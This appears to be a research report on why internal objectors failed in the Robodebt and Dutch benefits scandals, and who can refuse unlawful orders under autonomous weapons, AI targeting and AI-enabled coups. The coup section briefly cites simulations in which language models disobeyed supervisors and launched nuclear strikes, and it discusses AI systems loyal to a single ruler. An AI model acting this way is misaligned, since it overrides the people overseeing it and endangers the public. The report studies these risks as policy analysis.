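From 2013 Toeslagen also used a self-learning model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the model had scored them so high. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

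The model selected people for checks, and officials created the debts by applying the all-or-nothing rule. The case that set off the scandal, CAF 11 Hawaï, did not depend on the model. An anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, and in 2014 Toeslagen stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used it, treating them as a group.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

Sandra Palmen joined Toeslagen in 2016 to coordinate its legal work. Her role was to advise its management team directly and independently, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled against Toeslagen in a case from the Hawaï group. Within days Palmen wrote a memo advising the tax authority to compensate the parents. The chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, said the tax authority did not follow her advice.

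The memo is dated 13 March. The managers held an away day the next day, and working groups met on 16 and 23 March. Members of parliament later asked what part the memo had played in those meetings, according to the government's *Herziene antwoorden op de op 21 oktober jl. gestelde vragen*. The clearest sign of what happened to the memo is an internal comment from March 2020, quoted in PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), which records that Toeslagen had rejected a legal coordinator's proposal of March 2017 to end the Hawaï case. PwC, which the government hired to trace the memo, could not determine how far top officials and ministers had been involved. Palmen resigned from the job after about half a year.

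Toeslagen's director in 2017 later said in defence that some of the problems in the memo were already being dealt with, and that Toeslagen had ended the practice of suspending benefits before asking for evidence. That change may have protected new claimants, but it did not help parents who already had debts. The junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022) agreed that more action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery.

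Palmen had several advantages over Colleen Taylor. Palmen was a lawyer whose job was to give this kind of advice, she could approach the managers directly, and a recent court ruling supported her. Toeslagen's managers could still reject her advice without telling anyone outside. Even the committee that the government later set up to advise on compensation did not receive her memo. One official explained that the committee was looking for a solution for parents rather than examining the past.

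### How the Dutch affair came out

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the Hawaï parents, had fought Toeslagen for years before most of the country heard of the affair. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those families in August 2017. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL investigated the affair from 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents and answers. Officials inside the tax authority passed information to journalists and politicians. Unlike Palmen, they reported to people who had no stake in protecting Toeslagen. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019.

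Palmen's memo surfaced only during a parliamentary inquiry in late 2020, at which she testified. The inquiry's report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised the tax authority and ministers, as well as parliament, which had made the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in 2024. A year later, the opposition member Stultiens reminded the Tweede Kamer of the report's main message, that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow. Stultiens listed the Council of State, the Ombudsman and Palmen among those whose warnings the government had failed to take seriously.

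Disputes over hidden documents continued after Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024. In a 2025–26 debate in the Tweede Kamer, one speaker complained that the compensation effort had lasted more than 2,000 days, and credited a journalist and a lawyer with uncovering another internal memo. Lawyers for the parents told RTL Nieuws that the authorities still did not hand over underlying documents, even when asked.

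### Comparing the two cases

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Social Services' lawyers and managers from 2014, some front-line staff by 2016 | Toeslagen's legal coordinator by March 2017, and the managers she advised |
| Whom they told | Supervisors, the other department, the head of Human Services | The management team; other officials told journalists and politicians |
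| Who could stop it | The head of Human Services, ministers or a court | Managers in the Hawaï case; ministers, parliament or the Council of State for the rule |
| How long exposure took | Press coverage within months of the online launch; official admission in November 2019, over four years after the scheme began | Sustained press coverage from 2018, about four years after the Hawaï families lost their benefits; the memo surfaced in late 2020 |

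Automation explains the scale of Robodebt better than it explains the wrongdoing. The manual version of 2015 already raised debts by averaging income when people did not reply, with staff such as Taylor handling the files. After the outcry of early 2017, the minister for human services added a manual step before the department could raise any averaged debt, but averaging was still used in calculating roughly 52 to 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff. More people therefore worked on Robodebt in its later years, but they did not stop it, because human involvement does little good when staff have to follow the same unlawful rule.

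Still, the scheme could hardly have reached that size without software. Officers who had to phone employers would have found many of the false debts, and doing 866,857 reviews that way would have cost far too much. Automation let the government skip the step at which an ordinary clerk would have noticed the error, without needing any special courage.

Automation probably explains less in the Netherlands. The model influenced which families came under scrutiny and exposed people without Dutch nationality to more scrutiny. But people wrote the all-or-nothing rule, chose the Hawaï families and rejected Palmen's advice.

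Political pressure shaped both affairs. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop", and the Royal Commission described officials under intense pressure to find savings. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher line after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that almost all the officials it investigated had failed to challenge the scheme as concerns grew, and it blamed the culture and leadership of their agencies. Political pressure and failures like these can also occur in programmes that are not automated.

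### Why objecting failed

Like Hugh Thompson at My Lai, most of the objectors reported to people with a stake in what they were objecting to, in this case keeping the recoveries going. Their superiors seldom needed to punish them, because they could set an objection aside by rewording a briefing, leaving legal advice in draft, or thanking an employee for her suggestions. A duty to report, which some reformers want to impose on technical staff, would not have helped Taylor or Palmen, because both of them did report.

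Divided responsibility made it easier to do nothing. Social Services looked after the law and Human Services ran the system, so each could treat the problem as the other's. Paul McBride, a manager at Social Services, had helped warn Human Services that averaging would need new legislation. When he learned that the department was using it anyway, he decided that stopping the scheme was "not his responsibility", he told the inquiry in evidence that The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023) reports. (The Royal Commission did not accept that he had been unaware of the averaging until January 2017.)

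Outright refusal was rare, and a few more refusals probably would not have helped. In the manual stage, managers could have given a reluctant officer's files to someone else. Once notices went out automatically, an officer who declined to work on a case did not stop the letter. Only the people who controlled the software could have halted the letters, which is why Collins's unapproved intervention stands out, although she switched off only one part of the system.

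The outside bodies were independent but lacked either the facts or the power to act on them. The Ombudsman relied on the departments for information, and they deceived him. The tribunal recognised the legal flaw but decided one case at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records the Royal Commission's dismay that neither body, nor the privacy regulator, had hindered the scheme.

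Many of the reforms recommended by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make warnings harder to bury. Cabinet proposals would have to include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation. Officials at Social Services would have three months to finalise draft advice or record why they had not. Front-line staff would get better ways to give feedback, and a new or existing body would audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These measures would probably have helped the lawyers of 2014 more than Taylor, since the managers who received staff feedback would still decide what to do about it.

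### Whether the public would have found out anyway

The public would probably have learned of both scandals without the internal objectors. The victims received letters demanding money they did not owe and took those letters to journalists, lawyers and courts. In Australia, false debts were national news before Taylor wrote to Campbell, and recipients brought the decisive court cases. In the Netherlands, González Pérez was fighting for parents well before Palmen wrote her memo. Leaks from officials probably did expose the Dutch affair sooner, however.

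The internal warnings did more to establish blame than to stop either scheme. Without the 2014 legal advice, Australian officials could have presented Robodebt as an honest mistake about a complicated law. Instead, investigators could show that officials had hidden the advice from the Ombudsman. Palmen's memo likewise weakened Toeslagen's excuse that it had only followed the courts, since its own lawyer had recommended compensation as soon as a court ruled against the agency.

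Victims could not expose parts of the system that were left out of the letters they received. A Dutch parent could see the debt but not the risk score, and could not know that nationality had counted towards that score. The data protection authority established this only by investigating Toeslagen.

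## Who can refuse when an autonomous weapon carries out the order

Staff who objected to Robodebt could decline to work on a file, but the letters still went out because other people controlled the software. Autonomous weapons can put soldiers in a similar position. The duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order depends on someone receiving the order and being able to tell what it will do. When a weapon finds its own targets, each person who prepares it may carry out only a small part of the order, and perhaps none of them will see whom it kills.

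The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that hunts for any tank of one model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the area.

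Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. These include ships' guns that can shoot down approaching missiles without a person choosing each target.

### One order, from president to maintenance crew

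Suppose a president orders the air force to stop all road traffic leaving a besieged city, knowing that most of the travellers are refugees. The duty to disobey applies to people who receive orders, so it falls first on the air commander, who hears the order in plain words and can ask what "all traffic" means. Deliberately attacking civilians is one of the clearest war crimes, so the commander must refuse, but could offer to attack only military vehicles.

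If the commander agrees, a planner sets the weapon to target trucks and buses on a 20-kilometre stretch of road between dusk and dawn. A planner who knows that refugees use the road has the same duty to refuse as the commander. But if the commander has described the traffic as enemy troops, the planner has little reason to object.

The operator receives a mission file, checks that the drones work and launches them. The operator can refuse to launch and, if the drones keep a radio link, may be able to call them back. Without a link, the operator can refuse only before launch. But the file shows a type of vehicle and a box on a map, and it would look much the same for an attack on civilians as for a lawful attack on a supply convoy. The duty to disobey would apply only if something revealed that the attack was unlawful, such as live video of families on a bus.

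The drones, which have no legal duties, then find a bus and destroy it. The maintenance crew who charged the batteries and fitted the explosives could have grounded every drone by refusing to work, but they probably knew least about the mission. An order to charge a battery is not manifestly unlawful unless the crew know what the drone is for.

The duty to refuse therefore falls mainly on the people who set targets and limits in advance. They may do so hours before the attack and never see the bus. Engineers who taught the drone to recognise a truck may have finished years earlier, before anyone could have known about this road. Their work would be lawful in most settings, so they had no reason to refuse it, but carrying out an unlawful order can depend on it.

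Older weapons already separated people from the results to some degree. Horowitz gives the example of a pilot who fires a missile that homes in on radar. The pilot cannot supervise it after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Autonomous weapons increase this separation when they search larger areas for longer or choose among many possible targets.

### Who answers for the deaths

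Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule covers crimes by the planner and the operator, but it is hard to apply to a drone, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to use the drone was criminal, perhaps because the commander knew the drone could not distinguish a bus from an army truck.

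A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes officers who must take responsibility for AI recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". According to the article, Australian doctrine does not yet set out the standard to which the army would hold them.

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, meaning that people die wrongly and nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow starts from the principle that an army may kill only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. A sufficiently autonomous weapon might choose a target that its designers did not intend and its commander could not predict. It seems unfair to blame designers who warned of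 this risk or a commander who could not control the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

Horowitz replies that the law requires a responsible human for any weapon, whether a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone, because a person still decides to use it. A Defense Department official agreed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, placing responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would extend responsibility to engineers and procurement officers. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would use the same distinctions to judge an engineer who ignored a known fault differently from one who followed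 the proper procedures.

These replies answer much of Sparrow's argument when the danger was foreseeable, because deploying an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice. They are weaker when many people each make a small, understandable error. They also concern blame after the event, but refusal has to come before it. An army can make a commander answerable for everything a drone does and still have nobody who knows enough to stop it.

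### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. It does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2021 an American colonel said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. The think tank CSIS called him "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 rewrite did not add such a rule, yet the official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 still cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

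Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request input from an operator. Lawyers also review the weapon. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

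Any of the senior officials could refuse to approve a weapon long before a soldier had to refuse to use it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any official does, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked. Soldiers who use an approved weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, but the directive gives them no procedure for objecting to a mission.

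The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a regulatory gap for AI used to develop targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests closing the gap by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable and to operate within the law and the chain of command, but it does not mention a soldier's duty to disobey. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how a hurried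 revision would protect civilians and American troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

The deadline for a revised directive was 3 September, but there was no public sign of one by early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

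Congress may write some rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, mostly for the benefit of later investigators, and the military would collect reports of failures and near misses. An operator who wanted to refuse would be helped mainly by the ability to stop the weapon.

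### Whether the person approving a strike really checks

A person in the loop can refuse a mistaken strike only if they first doubt the machine. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. He doubted the warning, which reflected sunlight had triggered. Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025) recounts that Petrov kept the report from his superiors, although doctrine required him to pass it on, because he did not believe the United States would start a world war with so few missiles. In other accounts, he told them it was a false alarm.

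In either version, Petrov had a reason from outside the system to doubt the warning. He also had the authority to interpret the report before it went up the chain of command. An operator who sees only a recommended target and a confidence score has much less information for judging whether the recommendation is right.

Experiments suggest that many people defer to such recommendations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator less careful, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test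 training.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions to kill in two experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Neither experiment used trained officers with real lives at stake, so the exact rates may differ in a military headquarters.

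Evidence from real operations is harder to get and more contested. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report about Lavender, a system that suggested targets in Gaza, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove recounts the claim that personnel approved its suggestions after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

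The Cove's article also describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI system has recommended with 0.94 confidence. The ally's analysts spent sixteen hours building the case, and the commander's lawyer has 30 seconds to advise on it. The commander approves the strike, which turns out well, partly by luck. The article reminds officers that they "can say no" and proposes questions for the lawyer to ask every time, including whether the unit's evidence shows a lawful target without relying on the AI. Checking this would give the commander an independent reason for doubt, as Petrov had, but only if someone had gathered the evidence beforehand.

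Such problems make "in the loop" a weak guarantee. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the person must know or do. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just the car's speed. DiNapoli would ask instead whether people have meaningful control over the system as a whole. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval might not ensure control.

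Horowitz worries more about senior leaders than about front-line operators. Troops have training and standard procedures for their weapons, and their lives can depend on using them correctly. The same safeguards may not apply to a general or minister who trusts an AI dashboard too much. An error at that level could also shape many later orders, each of which might look lawful to the person receiving it.

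### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. According to *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, an article on the little-known site Developments Today, Maven supported more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. That averages about one strike every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each target, because teams can work in parallel and prepare lists in advance.

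That day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, close to an Iranian naval base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a total of at least 175 dead, most of them children. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not formally released the findings more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported in July. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

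Those officials broadly agree on the cause. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* summarises a New York Times report of 11 March that investigators had provisionally blamed a targeting mistake by US Central Command, which had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two officials also described the preliminary finding of American responsibility to The Intercept, and the Washington Post (2026) received similar confirmation. An official later told CNN that the investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but that further examination of failures going back years had delayed their release.

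Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. The newspaper reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

In July three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to check old intelligence, and had done so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said the officers did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war, Consortium News reported in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The Pentagon had by then published nothing to confirm or refute this.

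Developments Today gives a somewhat different account, in which Maven supplied the coordinates without flagging that a new building had appeared. Both accounts could be true, since an alert about the age of a file does not reveal that the site now contains a school. According to the same article, investigators traced the failure to stale intelligence rather than to a flaw in Maven's algorithms. This also fits CNN's account, because the software could have issued its alerts correctly and people could have ignored them.

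The Minab strike involved AI-assisted targeting rather than an autonomous weapon. The missile was reportedly a Tomahawk, which flies to a target people chose in advance. The sailors who launched it had little chance to refuse, because an order to hit a naval base in wartime looks lawful and they probably could not have known about the school. If CNN's sources are right, the people best placed to refuse were those who saw the alerts and could have kept the site off the list until someone checked it.

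The duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order would have done little to help them. An old file is a reason to check, but few officers would see it as clear evidence of a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Commanders can break that rule without intending to kill civilians or giving an order that their subordinates would recognise as criminal.

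### Putting control into the design

Santoro's article for the Modern War Institute argues against relying on an operator's final approval to control autonomous weapons. Suppose intelligence links an attack to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They may kill a family by firing too readily, or let a bomber through by hesitating. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should decide in advance how much of each risk to accept and build that balance into the system, because a tired operator with 90 seconds and no extra information is unlikely to do better. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess each target.

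Critics answer that battles are too varied for rules written in advance. Santoro replies that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably be hard for a single stressed operator too. That is fair when both have the same information. But an operator may have information the system lacks, as Petrov did, and removing the final approval would remove the chance to use it.

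The reports about Minab support part of Santoro's case. A hurried officer can carry on despite an alert. A system could instead keep a site off the strike list until someone had re-examined the intelligence, so that doing nothing would delay the attack. Someone would still have the authority to switch off the block, though, and a commander who wanted the list quickly might do so.

Design is a weaker safeguard against a government that intends to break the law. Santoro's proposal deals with mistakes and assumes that the people who set the limits want to protect civilians. In the example of the besieged city, the limits themselves were criminal. Engineers and planners could refuse to write them, but they would have to refuse before there were any victims to point to.

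Probasco and Jang consider adding a machine that watches the soldiers. Their imagined "Thompson drone", named after the pilot who intervened at My Lai, would fly over an operation and look for violations of the law of war. In 2025 they described it as not yet possible but increasingly plausible, since companies already advertised software that could tell unarmed civilians from combatants.

They distinguish three roles for such a drone. As a tool, it would only carry out a narrow task such as filming. As a coach, it could tell a lieutenant that the people ahead appeared to be civilians and urge a ceasefire, but the lieutenant could ignore it. As an enforcer, it could make the soldiers comply, in the extreme case by threatening to shoot them. A drone that reported the lieutenant to headquarters would fall between a coach and an enforcer.

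The coach might prevent a mistake, but it probably would not stop soldiers who already knew they were killing civilians. Reporting to headquarters would help only if headquarters wanted to know, and at My Lai the senior officers who received Thompson's account let the matter drop. An enforcer would have the power to stop the soldiers, which the other versions lack, but it could do great harm if it misread a fight.

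The drone would also follow the orders of the army that owned it. Probasco and Jang, who do not recommend giving drones this authority, see signs that senior leaders in Russia and China might use technical systems to avoid relying on lower-ranking soldiers. A commander could use an armed drone to stop a massacre or to threaten soldiers who refused to take part in one.

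## How many people must stay in the chain of command

A ruler who wants to turn an army on the public needs many soldiers to cooperate, but autonomous weapons could cut that number to a handful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A ruler who now needs willing soldiers, civil servants and workers could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. A strike would then achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped.

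Such loyalty can develop without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict.

Besides refusing orders, soldiers and police can overthrow a government that badly harms the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings also needs those citizens to prosper. Kulveit and colleagues compare a heavily automated state with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Those governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

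Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expresses a similar worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that one person or a few could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He includes democracies in this warning. They have safeguards against using the army at home, but tools that need few operators could make those safeguards easier to get around. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

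Armies also have ordinary reasons to employ fewer people. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) describes headquarters that have grown too large to coordinate well, and proposes AI agents for routine staff work. An army that took this advice might fight better, but fewer officers would see an order before it reached the troops.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Rulers hold people to a regime through loyalty, honour and the threat of punishment. None of these works on a machine, so AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. But a machine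 that disobeys unpredictably is a poor substitute for a soldier who refuses to shoot protesters, because it may endanger the public as much as the ruler.

The stronger objection is that Forethought's argument assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until armies have such robots, drones will still need people to charge, arm and repair them.

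### The arithmetic of a veto

A simple model illustrates how much the number of people could matter, though its figures don't estimate how real officials behave. Suppose an order needs n people, any of whom can stop it by refusing, and each refuses independently with probability p. The chance that everyone complies is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person refuses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 percent, the chance of at least one refusal is 23 percent with five people and 92 percent with fifty.

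Five percent is probably too low for an order that everyone recognises as criminal, judging by the 2025 survey of American troops, though it may be too high for an order that looks routine.

Vetoes also block lawful orders. If each person mistakenly refuses 1 percent of lawful orders, five people block about 5 percent and fifty people block about 39 percent. No army could work with that many lawful orders blocked, which is one reason commanders want to be able to replace anyone who refuses.

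An order can be much less likely to fail if the people who refuse it can be replaced. Suppose it needs only k of the n people to comply. If any 45 of the fifty are enough, at least six have to refuse before the order fails. When p, each person's chance of refusing, is 5 percent, this lowers the chance of failure from 92 percent to about 4 percent. If p rises to 20 percent, the order fails 95 percent of the time. A moderate rise in willingness to refuse can therefore be decisive even where a few dissenters would achieve almost nothing.

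People also copy each other. Suppose the fifty are soldiers in five units of ten, and everyone in a unit does what its officer does, so that only five decisions are independent. If every soldier is essential, copying reduces the chance that the order fails from 92 to 23 percent. But if the army can spare five of them, copying raises that chance from 4 to 23 percent, because one officer's refusal removes a whole unit of ten.

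Finally, a person who does not understand an order is unlikely to refuse it. If fifty officials approve an attack but only five know that the target is a crowd of protesters, the chance of a veto is again about 23 percent, and the other 45 signatures make the decision look more careful than it was.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

For decades, nuclear forces have required more than one person to act. Governments want nuclear weapons to work whenever a leader lawfully orders a launch and never otherwise. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes the two-person rule as a common way to manage this dilemma. Under a U.S. Air Force instruction, the rule is meant to stop a lone individual from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch keys were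 too far apart for one person to turn both at the same time.

The rule protects against a rogue officer, but much less against a president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American system. Only the president can order a nuclear launch. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew votes to launch when both its officers turn their keys, and two votes launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse.

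The launch system is designed so that no individual officer is indispensable. Other crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article by the air force's own public affairs staff. If every crew underground failed, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. The air force also screens out people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

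Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of the ten officers independently refuses with a probability of 5 percent. If each had a veto, they would block the launch 40 percent of the time. Under the real voting rule, at least four of the five crews must fail to vote to block it, which would happen about once in 2,400 attempts, even without the aircraft. On a missile submarine, a launch reportedly needs four particular people. If nobody could stand in for them, the same assumption gives a 19 percent chance of a veto, much higher than for the ten officers under the voting rule.

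Launch officers also have little basis for refusing. The coded message that reaches them is reportedly about 150 characters long and does not explain why the president wants to attack. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre that receives the order, and the head of US Strategic Command, would know enough to recognise it as unlawful. They would also have time to ask questions, unless missiles were already on their way to the US, in which case the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

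Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it was implausible, though theoretically possible, that these officers would carry out an illegal order. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, however, argues that the procedure favours speed so strongly that a president could rush commanders into an unlawful first strike. Neither view has been tested in practice. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told military leaders to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. He had no legal authority to intervene, and nobody knows what the officers would have done.

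The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020) proposes that two other officials must agree before the command centre passes on a launch order. Either could veto the order as illegal or unwise, or because the president seemed mentally unfit. The organisation favours the officials next in line for the presidency. The president cannot fire the top three, who are the vice president and two leaders of Congress. The government already tracks their whereabouts for emergencies. If it could not reach them quickly after a nuclear attack, the president could decide with one of them, or alone.

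Knight-Boyle finds serious problems with any second approver. A defence secretary whom the president appointed would be a weak check, an approver might be dead or out of reach in a crisis, and a veto over the commander-in-chief may be unconstitutional. Choosing officials whom the president cannot fire addresses the first problem, and the emergency rule addresses the second. The veto may still be unconstitutional, and even these officials, the vice president and the leaders of Congress, may be the president's closest allies. Only the administration can adopt the proposal, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would choose to limit their own power.

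### Proposals for dividing control of autonomous weapons

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. An army could keep its existing ranks and put each small group of weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could use a large force only if the officers below agreed. Alternatively, the weapons could fight as one force, but several people would have to approve the orders given to it, and a major change of objective would need more approvals than a minor one.

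Separate groups are a good defence only if a coup needs most of them. As Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Suppose an army has fifty drone groups and a plotter needs three to seize the capital. Even if each group's officer independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the plotter has an 89 percent chance of finding at least three who are willing. The others might still fight back, but officers who think a coup has already succeeded are less likely to resist it. A plotter who controlled military communications could encourage that belief.

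Joint approval avoids this problem, because a plotter cannot make up for a missing approval by finding volunteers elsewhere. But a commander could evade it by dividing a large operation into orders small enough to need only one signature each. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describes the same danger in software, where an autonomous system can reach a harmful result through steps that each look permissible. Approvers would have to consider the combined effect of recent orders as well as the one in front of them.

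Forethought also raises the possibility of a court that could veto unlawful orders. Judges are often harder to dismiss than officers, but they would depend on the army for the facts, as Australia's Ombudsman depended on the departments that ran Robodebt. Judges could review a plan to put drones on the streets of the capital more easily than an order in the middle of a battle. Forethought warns that if AI systems deferred fully to a committee of legal interpreters, the committee could stage a coup itself. A veto is safer than complete control over how weapons interpret the law because a court that can only block orders cannot start an attack, although it could obstruct a lawful defence.

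A more tentative suggestion from Forethought is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, but only human soldiers could put down an uprising. Soldiers could then still refuse if a ruler ordered them to attack the public. However, a ruler might get around the ban by describing protesters as foreign agents, and Forethought expects dangerous edge cases. The ban would also have to cover general-purpose robots that could quickly be adapted for fighting, and it would not protect civilians abroad.

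A hard-coded off-switch would let a person shut weapons down remotely, without relying on the AI to recognise a coup. It is hard to decide who should hold the switch. A president with the only switch could disable units that resisted an unlawful order, and a hacker who reached it could disarm the country. If several officials each had a switch, any one of them could stop a coup but could also mistakenly stop a lawful defence.

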